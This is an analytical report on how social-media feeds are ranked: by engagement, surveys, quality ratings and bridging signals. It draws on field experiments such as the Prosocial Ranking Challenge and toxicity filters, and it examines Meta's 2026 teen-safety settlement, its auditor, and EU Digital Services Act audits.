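Facebook would have missed the result on notifications if it had run the experiment for the usual length of time, because the test would have shown that fewer notifications meant less use. In a post quoted by the blog *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the company's analysts say they kept it going for a year because they had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. Meta (2022) later reported that Instagram had substantially reduced notifications without any decline in engagement, by choosing those most likely to change what a user did.

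These cases don't show how often engagement recovers after a quality improvement first lowers it. Sigerson and colleagues warn that reversals get more attention in published work because they are interesting. Platforms also tend to stop tests early when the first results are very bad, so they may never learn in which of those tests engagement would have recovered. Facebook would have needed a longer test to learn whether sessions would recover or keep falling under its stronger "bad for the world" demotion.

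### Sessions, revenue and the companies' case

Companies defend their guardrails on use by arguing that people leave products that don't engage them, and the long-run evidence partly supports this. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept randomly chosen users on mostly chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to come back, and the losses lasted for months or years. Users in Twitter's group, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A platform can't protect users who have left, and some will move to a competitor with weaker rules.

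But these experiments replaced the whole ranking system, including its quality measures, so they don't show that a modest demotion would drive people away. Less use also doesn't prove that a product is worse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, removing posts that appeal only to impulse makes visits shorter but more valuable.

Small changes in use matter to Meta. On a conference call on 29 July 2026, Susan Li, its chief financial officer, told investors that revenue depends on how engaging Meta's services are and how well the company makes money from that engagement. She said that the largest single improvement it had ever made to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. The new system draws on more of each user's history. If Instagram's 2 billion daily users opened the app ten times a day on average, this would mean 30 million more sessions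 a day. If Instagram brought in half of Meta's $59.4 billion in quarterly advertising revenue, and revenue rose in line with sessions, the change would be worth about $45 million a quarter.

By that standard, the hypothetical demotion would lose 0.10% of sessions, or two-thirds of what Meta gained from its biggest Reels improvement. A manager whose bonus or reputation depended on sessions would need a strong reason to accept that loss.

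Li added that reshares and time spent had risen particularly strongly, and called both strong indicators that Instagram was matching people with better content. The rise in sessions is better evidence of this than the rise in time spent, because people more often make a deliberate choice to open an app than to watch one more video. Reshares are also doubtful evidence, since participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that widely reshared posts tended to be of lower quality. None of the three measures shows whether the update changed how much harmful material people saw. Instagram could check this by surveying users with and without the new ranking about their bad experiences, as it has done for earlier changes.

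## Can a feed be ranked by something other than engagement, and at what cost?

Platforms can use surveys to choose which posts to show, as well as to judge a ranking change. At the workshop behind the 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual posts. Survey answers, quality ratings and settings that users choose are all non-engagement signals, meaning information used in ranking that isn't a record of clicks, watch time or other activity. Platforms normally add these signals to engagement predictions instead of replacing the predictions.

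### From a survey answer to a place in the feed

The Chinese video app Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Users respond to fewer than 2% of these questions, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer about once every hundred days at most, far too rarely to rank a feed by that person's own answers.

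The platform therefore trains a model on everyone's answers and uses it to predict how each user would rate each post. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula that TikTok uses to include such predictions. In simplified form, it is:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action) + Σ (weight of answer × predicted probability of answer)

In the earlier example in which a comment counted for fifteen likes, the dog photo scored 0.25 and the parking argument 0.49. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the photo worth their time, and a 30% chance for the argument:

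| Weight of the survey answer | Dog photo | Parking argument | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | Argument |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.64 | Argument |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 | Dog photo |

The survey changes the order only if its weight is above 0.8. A platform can truthfully say that it ranks by what users find worthwhile even if it gives their answers too little weight to change the order.

### Few answers and noisy predictions

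One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. If a model with such weak predictions is well calibrated, it will give most posts a prediction close to the average. If it predicted 50% for the dog photo and 40% for the argument, the argument would rank first even with a survey weight of 1.

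The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. In this invented example, frequent users are more likely to answer but less likely to enjoy the video:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the survey | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Liked the video | 200 | 400 | 600 (60%) |
| Answered | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Answered that they liked it | 8 | 4 | 12 (48%) |

TikTok addresses this with a second model that predicts how likely each person is to answer, then weights each answer by the inverse of that probability. In this example, a frequent user's answer would count 25 times and an occasional user's 100 times, which gives the correct figure of 60%. As with Instagram's survey, though, weighting can't correct for grievances that the platform has no record of.

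Kuaishou asks users to rate a video only after they have watched at least seven seconds or half of it, so it gets no ratings of videos that people skip immediately.

Ranking by a prediction can also make the prediction less accurate. The posts with the highest predicted ratings include many that the model overrates, and the platform then shows those posts most. Creators may also learn to make posts that earn good ratings without being any better, much as misleading thumbnails spread when YouTube ranked videos by clicks. A platform can check whether its predictions are still accurate by continuing to survey users about randomly chosen views and comparing their answers with the predictions. Kuaishou's system also retrains continuously on new answers.

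### What survey-trained ranking has achieved

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Facebook's older rules identified a video as a match for someone's interests, they were correct 48.3% of the time. The new model was correct 63.2% of the time. Facebook modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

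*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, tested a different question, which asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The model boosts a video if it predicts at least a 76% chance of a positive answer, demotes it if the predicted chance is below 38%, and otherwise leaves its score unchanged.

| Survey question | Platform | Reported changes |
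|---|---|---|
| Does this match your interests? | Facebook Reels | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84%, engagement +5.2%, rule violations −0.34% |
| Will you return for more like this? | Unnamed platform, tested by Meta staff | Sessions +0.03%, reported content −1.36%, "not interested" −2.6% |
| Is this suitable for TikTok? | TikTok | User reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57%, "inappropriate" answers −2.06% |

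The second row treats the results as percentages, though Bakhshi and colleagues also call them percentage points.

The ratings on Facebook come from the same question that trained the model, so they were likely to improve. Rule violations are a more independent check, and they barely fell, which is unsurprising because a video can match someone's interests and still harm them. A teenager with an eating disorder might truthfully say that extreme dieting videos closely match her interests, and her answer would help the feed find more of them.

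TikTok asks users more directly about harmful content. Those who say a video is unsuitable, or suitable only for adults, are then asked why, with choices such as sexual, hateful or violent content. The system predicts each answer separately and can weight each differently, but the improvements were only about 2%. Facebook had a larger effect in a narrower area in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues report that adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test.

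Small changes to a survey question can affect how well its answers predict what users do. Bakhshi and colleagues tried to predict whether users would come back the next day. Without survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding answers about returning raised this to 83%, but answers about interests or whether a video was worth the user's time made no significant difference. A company will naturally prefer the question that predicts return visits. But people may intend to return to videos they wish they could stop watching, so this question is a better guide to the company's interests than to users' wellbeing.

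YouTube also predicts survey answers for all its users and includes them in its ranking. Several participants in the workshop found that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. This may be why one YouTube survey offered mostly positive options, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for how much these answers changed what people watched.

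X has a stated goal that seems to require such surveys. Its owner, Elon Musk, has said that the company wants to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", or time that people don't later wish they had spent differently. He repeated this in January 2025, when he complained that negative posts increased the time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have spent. X may measure regret elsewhere, but its published ranking system predicts only actions. The closest of these to regret are tapping "not interested", muting an author and reporting a post, and a person who regrets hours of scrolling may do none of them.

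### Quality ratings and user controls

A quality rating scores the post itself, regardless of who sees it. Paid raters or a model trained on their ratings can assign it. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook has used how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere as a sign of its quality. Pinterest combines quality labels with surveys, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, explained the need for these signals by comparing some engaging posts to a "car crash we can't look away from".

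Ratings avoid unrepresentative answers, but they replace the user's judgement with the rater's. User controls let people decide for themselves, by asking to see less of a topic, blocking an account or choosing a chronological feed. However, most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users used any control apart from following accounts, although one had raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find.

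Controls can improve the feed even for people who never use them, because a platform can predict who would. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It trained a model on signals such as tapping the X in the corner of a post. When it used the model's predictions in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Some users report posts to hurt rivals, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

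### Approval across groups and stated values

Posts that attack one side often get enthusiastic responses from the other. A platform can reduce this advantage by favouring posts that people on both sides approve of, a method known as bridging-based ranking. One way to do this is to score each post by its approval in the less approving group:

| Post | Approval among Democrats | Approval among Republicans | Average | Lower of the two |
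|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Report on repairs to a bridge | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Ranking by the lower figure instead of the average moves the repairs ahead of the attack. In 2020, Facebook's researchers found that content with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality, with less bullying in the comments. X uses a related method to choose which Community Notes (corrections written by users) to show under posts. In 2022, Twitter's researchers found that readers rated the notes this method selected as more helpful.

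These results concern comments and corrections, so they are only indirect evidence about feeds. The method also depends on which groups the platform chooses. Democrats and Republicans may both approve of a video that mocks an unpopular minority, and their approval of a self-harm video doesn't show whether it is safe for a teenager.

Language models can now score posts for almost any quality someone can describe. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024), researchers used similar classifiers to reorder readers' comments on news articles, and people found the discussions more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, which moved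 hostile political posts down the feed, used the same kind of scoring.

A scoring system could also account for a user's state of mind. In *First, do no harm*, Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) propose a formula, RankAid, that penalises harmful items more heavily the more vulnerable the user is. They tested it only in a simulation with film ratings and invented levels of vulnerability. Harmful films disappeared from the top ten, but a standard measure of how well the list matched people's tastes fell by about a quarter to a third. The simulation doesn't show whether a platform could recognise a person in crisis or whether the re-ranked list would help them.

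### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent field trial of such methods. The researchers held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. They tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election.

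Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts on a page to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The team randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five methods or to a control group of 2,729 whose feeds stayed in the platforms' own order. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same delay, so slower loading can't explain the results.

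| Method | Change to the feed | Effect on hostility between parties, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar posts | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
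| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from reliable sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations on average across the five methods. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. Part of the reduction came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

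The effect is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the trial had ten main outcomes. If none of the methods had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The case for a real effect is stronger because all five estimates were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar reduction on X.

The trial found no significant effect on wellbeing, measured by how often people said they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. But only 3,739 people completed the final survey. By the earlier formula, adjusted for the smaller control group, comparing their answers would reliably detect only effects of about 0.1 standard deviations or more. The team also accounted for people's earlier answers, which makes somewhat smaller effects detectable. In the 2020 experiment,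 leaving Facebook altogether improved emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit from reordering part of a feed.

People reported slightly worse experiences. Their combined score on the Neely Center's questions fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow to their feeds, and news can be upsetting. Add News also didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. Moving bridging posts up and toxic posts down reduced hostility about as much as Add News did without significantly worsening people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five methods.

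The cost in engagement differed between platforms:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

The claim in the paper's subtitle, less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", holds only for X, and even there Diverse Approval reduced the time people spent. The gains from the other methods suggest that X's ranking was not maximising the time these users spent, so the platform might have been able to reduce hostility and increase use at once. However, the extension worked only on desktop browsers, and participants also used their phones, so a change to the whole feed could have larger effects, both good and bad.

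### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler change in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In 2022, they recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, a browser extension kept a randomly chosen group from seeing toxic posts and comments. It hid a post or comment if a model predicted that at least three in ten people would consider it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. The extension hid 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

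| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9.2%) |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on related sites without the filter | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Toxicity of what users posted on Facebook | −30% |
| Toxicity of what users posted on Twitter | −25% |

The fourth row shows that users spent some of their time elsewhere, notably on Reddit. A company that wants less abuse might therefore still hesitate to hide toxic posts, since it may lose users to competitors that don't. The last two rows suggest that the friends and followers of people with the filter would see less abuse too.

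The team ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to test whether toxic posts make users better or worse off. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The team also asked how much people would need to be paid to read similar posts again, and found some evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. Swearing made no difference. Apparently, people can be curious about a hateful post and still prefer not to have seen it.

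In a second experiment, a similar filter worsened users' mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. With the filter, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. A comparison group for whom the extension hid a similar number of harmless posts showed no such change, so gaps in the feed don't explain the result.

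The team's explanation is that many toxic posts come from people whom users know or whose politics they share, so someone who can't see a friend's furious post also misses what the friend is upset about. As evidence, the team found that the harm was greater among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics.

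This is a careful experiment, but it needs repeating before platforms act on it. Its margin of error allows for an effect from about 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. The team reports that the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either of two scales rose by 12 percentage points. If scores followed a bell curve and everyone got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, at most 6% of people would cross the cutoff on any one scale. So either the harm fell mainly on people near the cutoff, or the 12-point figure is partly due to chance. The result also seems to conflict with Piccardi and colleagues' finding that people felt less angry and sad while scrolling when their feeds had fewer hostile posts. Both could be true if the posts are unpleasant to read but people feel lonely when they lose touch with friends' quarrels.

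### Does the lost engagement come back?

Advocates of non-engagement signals often say that a platform will lose some engagement at first but keep more of its users in the long run. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily users. People who had worked at large platforms wrote in Lawfare that companies must look beyond engagement if they want to last.

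The best evidence for the pattern still comes from older tests at Facebook and YouTube, in which fewer notifications, less clickbait or fewer tabloid-style videos eventually led to more use. For surveys, several platforms told the 2024 workshop that at least one of their prediction models was correlated with long-term retention, though others were not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since reported that use rose without an initial loss, which is a better result than the claim requires. But Bakhshi and colleagues' test lasted only 14 days, and they caution that it doesn't establish long-run value. The gain in sessions was also only a fifth of what Instagram got from its best improvement to the ranking of Reels. And companies are more likely to publish successes than surveys that drove people away.

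Removing clickbait makes the product better at what people came for, because clickbait disappoints those who click on it. Filtering out hostility is riskier for engagement, since a nasty argument may be what holds someone's attention. The first toxicity experiment ended after six weeks, too early to rule out a recovery in time spent. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for months, which Stray and colleagues think was long enough for people to settle into new habits, yet time on Facebook and Reddit was still lower on average. A platform that reduces hostility should therefore be prepared for a small, lasting drop in time spent.

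Giving up personalised ranking altogether would reduce use of a platform far more than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did. In an experiment with 5 million users of an Indian video platform, Kalra (2024) gave some of them a feed of randomly chosen posts. Those users saw 27% less content that was hostile to minorities, but they used the platform 35% less.

### Who decides what is good for users?

The usual objection to ranking for wellbeing is that it is paternalistic, because a company decides that people should see something other than what they choose to click on. Ekstrand and colleagues similarly criticize recommendation systems designed for social good because the designers decide what counts as good and how to measure it, while users can respond only in the ways the designers allow. The researchers want users, creators and others the systems affect to help set the goals and judge the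 results.

A company that ranks by engagement is also making a choice for its users, because it gives more weight to what they do on impulse than to what they say they want. Ranking by their survey answers is arguably less paternalistic than ranking by their clicks, at least when they would recognise the survey question as being about their own interests.

The objection is stronger when a platform pursues goals that users haven't chosen. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge agreed to be in an experiment, but a platform could use the same methods to change the political feelings of millions of people without asking them. A company can also use surveys to disguise such a decision. Participants in the 2024 workshop noted that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said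 that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation.

Good intentions are not enough either, since a platform that assumed a toxicity filter would help might have made its users lonelier.

Letting people set their own feeds would answer much of the objection, but few people change their settings, so the default would still decide what most people see. Users' wishes also can't settle everything. In Milli and colleagues' study, ranking posts by what users wanted did little to reduce attacks on the other political side. The target of an abusive post has an interest in how far it spreads, even if everyone who sees it is happy to read it.

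Other interventions leave more of the decision to the user. After their second experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggested covering toxic posts with a label and letting people choose whether to open them, and treating posts from friends more leniently than those from influencers and institutions. They did not test either idea in that experiment, but a platform could compare both with outright hiding in an A/B test and also ask users how lonely they felt.

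## What do laws and courts require platforms to measure?

For most of social media's history, companies have chosen whether to test a feed's effects and whether to disclose the results, but the law now removes some of that choice. In the United States, a consent judgment of 26 August 2026 (a settlement that a court can enforce as an order) requires Meta to evaluate regularly how often teenagers see content unsuitable for their age, and to take steps to reduce that exposure. The European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act require platforms to assess the risks to children and act on them. None of the three sets a maximum level of exposure, so their effect depends largely on who chooses the measure and who sees the results.

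### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries found against Meta within days of each other in March 2026. New Mexico had sued under its consumer protection law, accusing Meta of exposing children to sexual exploitation and misleading the public about the safety of its apps. The jury agreed and set penalties of $375 million. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund to reduce harm to young people. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, puts the New Mexico judgment at nearly $1 billion.

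In Los Angeles, a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood sued Meta and Google over her injuries. The jury found that the companies had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users about the risks, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026). The jury awarded her $6 million, and both companies have appealed.

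The Los Angeles jury decided whether the design of two products had harmed one person. It didn't have to judge any published figure, and an average across all users couldn't have settled the question. Meta's public assurances were central to the New Mexico case, and its enforcement reports include such assurances. But that jury decided whether the company had misled people, not whether prevalence is a misleading measure.

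In a third case, a group of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging among other things that its reports of low prevalence misled the public because its own surveys had found far more harm. Four of the states went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Meta settled the following week, so the jury never decided whether a company can mislead people with an accurate prevalence figure while holding survey results that look much worse.

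### What Meta agreed to

The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) records that the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, with technical experts as well as lawyers. The judge signed the judgment on 26 August and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay the states up to about $17 billion over ten years.

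Many of the obligations include a number. The last row below comes from the judgment. The other details come from the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

| Obligation towards users under 18 | Required level |
|---|---|
| Daily time limit, unless a parent lifts it | 2 hours |
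| Night-time block, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6 am |
| Replies to teenagers' reports of harmful content | 90% within six hours |
| Telling children, teenagers and adults apart | Set thresholds for accuracy, within a year |
| Exposure to age-inappropriate content | None: Meta must evaluate it regularly and take steps to reduce it |

The target for replies is easy to check but covers little of the harm. Béjar estimated in 2021 that users reported about 1% of their bad experiences. Even if a better reporting tool raised that to 10%, a company that met the target exactly would reply within six hours to only 9% of bad experiences, and it could reply without removing anything.

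Only a parent can lift the time limit, so it is stricter than the TikTok prompt that cut teenagers' use by 1.4%. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, points out that Meta must also detect teenagers' attempts to get round the limits. But the time limit doesn't affect which posts teenagers see in the two hours it allows.

### Measuring what teenagers see

The duty to evaluate exposure goes further than Meta's quarterly reports, whose prevalence figures average over users of all ages. To measure teenagers' exposure, a platform must first know which users are teenagers. Suppose 80 of every 100 teenagers have teen accounts, where 1% of views are of unsuitable posts, and the other 20 have registered as adults, where the rate is 3%. If they all view the same number of posts, the true rate for teenagers is 1.4%, but measuring only teen accounts gives 1%. When better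 age checks identify the other 20, the measured rate could rise at first, even though nobody's feed has got worse.

The judgment's definitions also rely on Meta's own rules about what is suitable for teenagers, which Meta can change. In October 2025, for example, it said it would use PG-13 film standards to guide what teenagers see on Instagram. If Meta loosened its rules, measured exposure would fall even if teenagers saw the same posts.

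One category in the judgment is called "Sensitive Aggregate Content". The name points to cumulative harm, which prevalence measures poorly even when a company calculates it for teenagers alone. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers each view 1,000 posts a week. Most of them, 950, see 10 dieting videos each, while the other 50 see 300 each. The company could reduce the total in two ways:

| | Dieting videos as a share of all views | Teenagers who see more than 100 a week |
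|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2.45% | 50 |
| Nobody sees more than 100 a week | 1.45% | 0 |
| The 950 light viewers see none, and the rest see as many as before | 1.50% | 50 |

The two changes look almost equally good by share of views, but the second does nothing for the teenagers most at risk. It might also be easier to make, since people who rarely watch dieting videos won't miss them. To see the difference, Meta would have to count how many teenagers exceed a weekly threshold, which somebody would have to choose.

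There are two reasons for leaving out a numerical target. The states would have had to choose it before an independent auditor had checked the baseline, and a company under pressure to meet a target has an incentive to change the definition or the labelling instead of the feed. The states could have avoided the first problem by setting the target after a year of audited measurement. Without a target, Meta must take steps to reduce exposure, but even a fall from 2.45% to 2.44% would count as a reduction.

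### The auditor

An independent auditor will check Meta's work. Bansal and Hendrix report that Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, which will have access to Meta's staff, systems, internal documents and raw data. This access goes well beyond the scope of Barnett's assessment of YouTube's violative view rate. With raw data, an auditor could estimate Meta's error rates by having its own reviewers label some of the posts Meta has already labelled.

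The auditor's approval of Meta's metrics may matter even more, because the auditor could refuse to accept a share of views as the only measure of cumulative harm, or insist that Meta relabel old samples when a definition changes. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the states' committee. Its other recommendations do not bind Meta.

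According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), the auditor and the states will regularly assess whether the new features have been implemented and whether they work. An auditor can check implementation by looking at whether the app locks after two hours. Checking whether the lock works requires finding out if teenagers who have it sleep longer or see fewer harmful posts than they would without it, which is best done with an A/B test.

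Such a comparison leaves some teenagers without a protection, so the auditor also judges whether tests that suspend safety features are reasonable. Banning all such tests would make it harder to discover that a feature doesn't work, or that it does harm, as one toxicity filter apparently did. But a test can be much larger than it needs to be. Suppose a feature spares each teenager two upsetting posts a month. Withholding it from 100,000 teenagers for six months would expose them to 1.2 million extra upsetting posts in total. About 6,400 teenagers in each group are enough to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on mood, and a test of that size would reduce the extra posts to about 77,000. An auditor can ask for this calculation before a test starts, and can require the company to stop the test once it has its answer.

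### What the public will learn

The settlement gives the states the "real transparency" that the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said it brings, but the public will get much less, because the auditor's reports are confidential and Meta has to release only a summary. Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people who work on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent verification of Meta's statements was important, but that the public was unlikely to see the actual data.

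Allen's point matters because summaries can leave out the choices that determine a figure. A reported 10% fall in exposure means little unless readers know whether the definition, the labellers or the mix of accounts changed that year. Meta could publish those details without revealing anything about individual users, as Pinterest has done for its method.

Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, criticized the settlement more harshly in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), a discussion held the day after the announcement. He called it a Trojan horse that would steer the country towards letting the industry regulate itself, with no real disclosure of harm. He also said he could see no monitoring of internal data, though he stressed that he had spent only an hour with the text. The auditor's access to raw data answers the second complaint, but the first largely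 stands as far as the public is concerned.

The auditor will produce five annual reports, while the payments run for ten years. It is hard to establish a trend from five reports, particularly if the method changes between them.

The judgment also forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features, but the audit does not cover this ban. For example, the auditor might learn that a small group of teenagers sees hundreds of unsuitable posts a week, while Meta tells parents that such posts make up a fraction of a percent of views. The auditor's job does not include checking that statement against the data, so the states would have to notice the mismatch themselves and go back to court, where they would face the question that the Oakland jury never answered.

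The text of the agreement does not mention a research foundation, although Scientific American reported that one will study teenagers' wellbeing online. The states can spend their money on youth mental health and similar programmes, and some may pay for research, but that would be a weaker commitment than a foundation with a guaranteed budget and access to data.

### The chronological option

By Monday 28 December 2026, Meta must also let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised. The four months allowed from the date the judgment took effect end on Sunday the 27th, but a clause on weekends moves the deadline to Monday.

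The option could reduce some kinds of harmful content and increase others. Chronological feeds did both on Facebook in 2020, probably in part because they lost the platform's demotions. Whether the new feed keeps Meta's filters and demotions may therefore matter more for teenagers than whether it shows the newest posts first.

Few are likely to use it, judging by how few people chose to hide like counts on Instagram. Those who do choose a chronological feed will also differ from those who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups won't show what the feed does to them. Meta could instead invite a random half of teenagers to try it. Suppose that 6% of the invited half switch, compared with 1% of the others, and that bad experiences are 0.5 percentage points less common across the whole invited half. The invitation changed the feeds of only 5% of them, so the effect on those teenagers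 is:

0.5 points ÷ 0.05 = 10 percentage points

If about 20% of teenagers normally report a bad experience, detecting a difference of half a percentage point would take around 100,000 survey answers from each of the two groups being compared. Instagram collected more than that in its 2021 survey.

### Features, rivals and compromise

Critics say that the settlement doesn't address the main cause of harm. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that Meta earns its money by selling young people's attention, so a design that holds their attention serves the business as intended. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, says that the agreement doesn't disrupt personalisation. They are right that the ordinary feed will still predict what a teenager will watch. But if Meta takes the duty to reduce exposure seriously,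 it will have to change what that feed recommends, so the lack of a target for reducing exposure is a bigger weakness than the lack of a ban on personalisation.

Meta (2026) presents the agreement as an industry standard that will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt it, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is partly true, since users spent more time on other sites when the first filter tested by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts. Meta's position also suits its interests. If its rivals accept similar rules, Meta's own limits tighten to one hour a day, with an overnight limit from 10 pm to 7 am, and it owes the states about $5 billion more. But it no longer loses teenagers to apps with looser limits.

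The displacement Meta describes is also a problem for the audit, because a fall in teenagers' exposure on Instagram would count as progress even if they saw the same videos on TikTok instead. Only a survey that covers many services, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, could detect this shift.

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, called the settlement "a win-win situation" for the states, Meta, parents and minors, and thinks TikTok and YouTube have every incentive to join rather than face a lawsuit. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, adds that a settlement is a compromise, which rarely satisfies advocacy groups with a mission. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected the states to get everything they asked for, but it doesn't show that they got the best deal available.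 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, stayed out of the settlement. He told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that the settlement doesn't go as far as what his state had already secured in court.

### The European Union's audits

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest services to assess "systemic risks" across the whole platform, rather than for a list of features. They must do this at least once a year, and again before they launch anything likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, harm to children, and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The company must consider how its recommendation system contributes to each. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as changes to the ranking.

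Each company chooses how to measure the risks, so one platform could report prevalence, another survey results and a third only a description of its safety teams, and a reader couldn't compare them. The law does require some figures, including error rates for moderation software, but these describe the moderation system and don't show how much harmful material people saw.

Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit. The platform chooses and pays the auditor without a regulator's agreement, whereas the attorneys general have an auditor whom Meta could not choose alone. If the audit opinion is not positive, the company must follow the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why it won't. Platforms must publish the risk assessments and audit reports, though they may remove confidential information. Europeans can therefore read much more of these documents than Americans will of Meta's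 audit, and researchers can apply for the underlying data under Article 40.

The European law also gives users of every age a feed option that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict their interests. A company can weaken this right by making the choice temporary. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had opted out of it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice last for Dutch users. The American option will also need a check that the choice lasts, since a teenager who has to choose again every time the app opens will soon give up.

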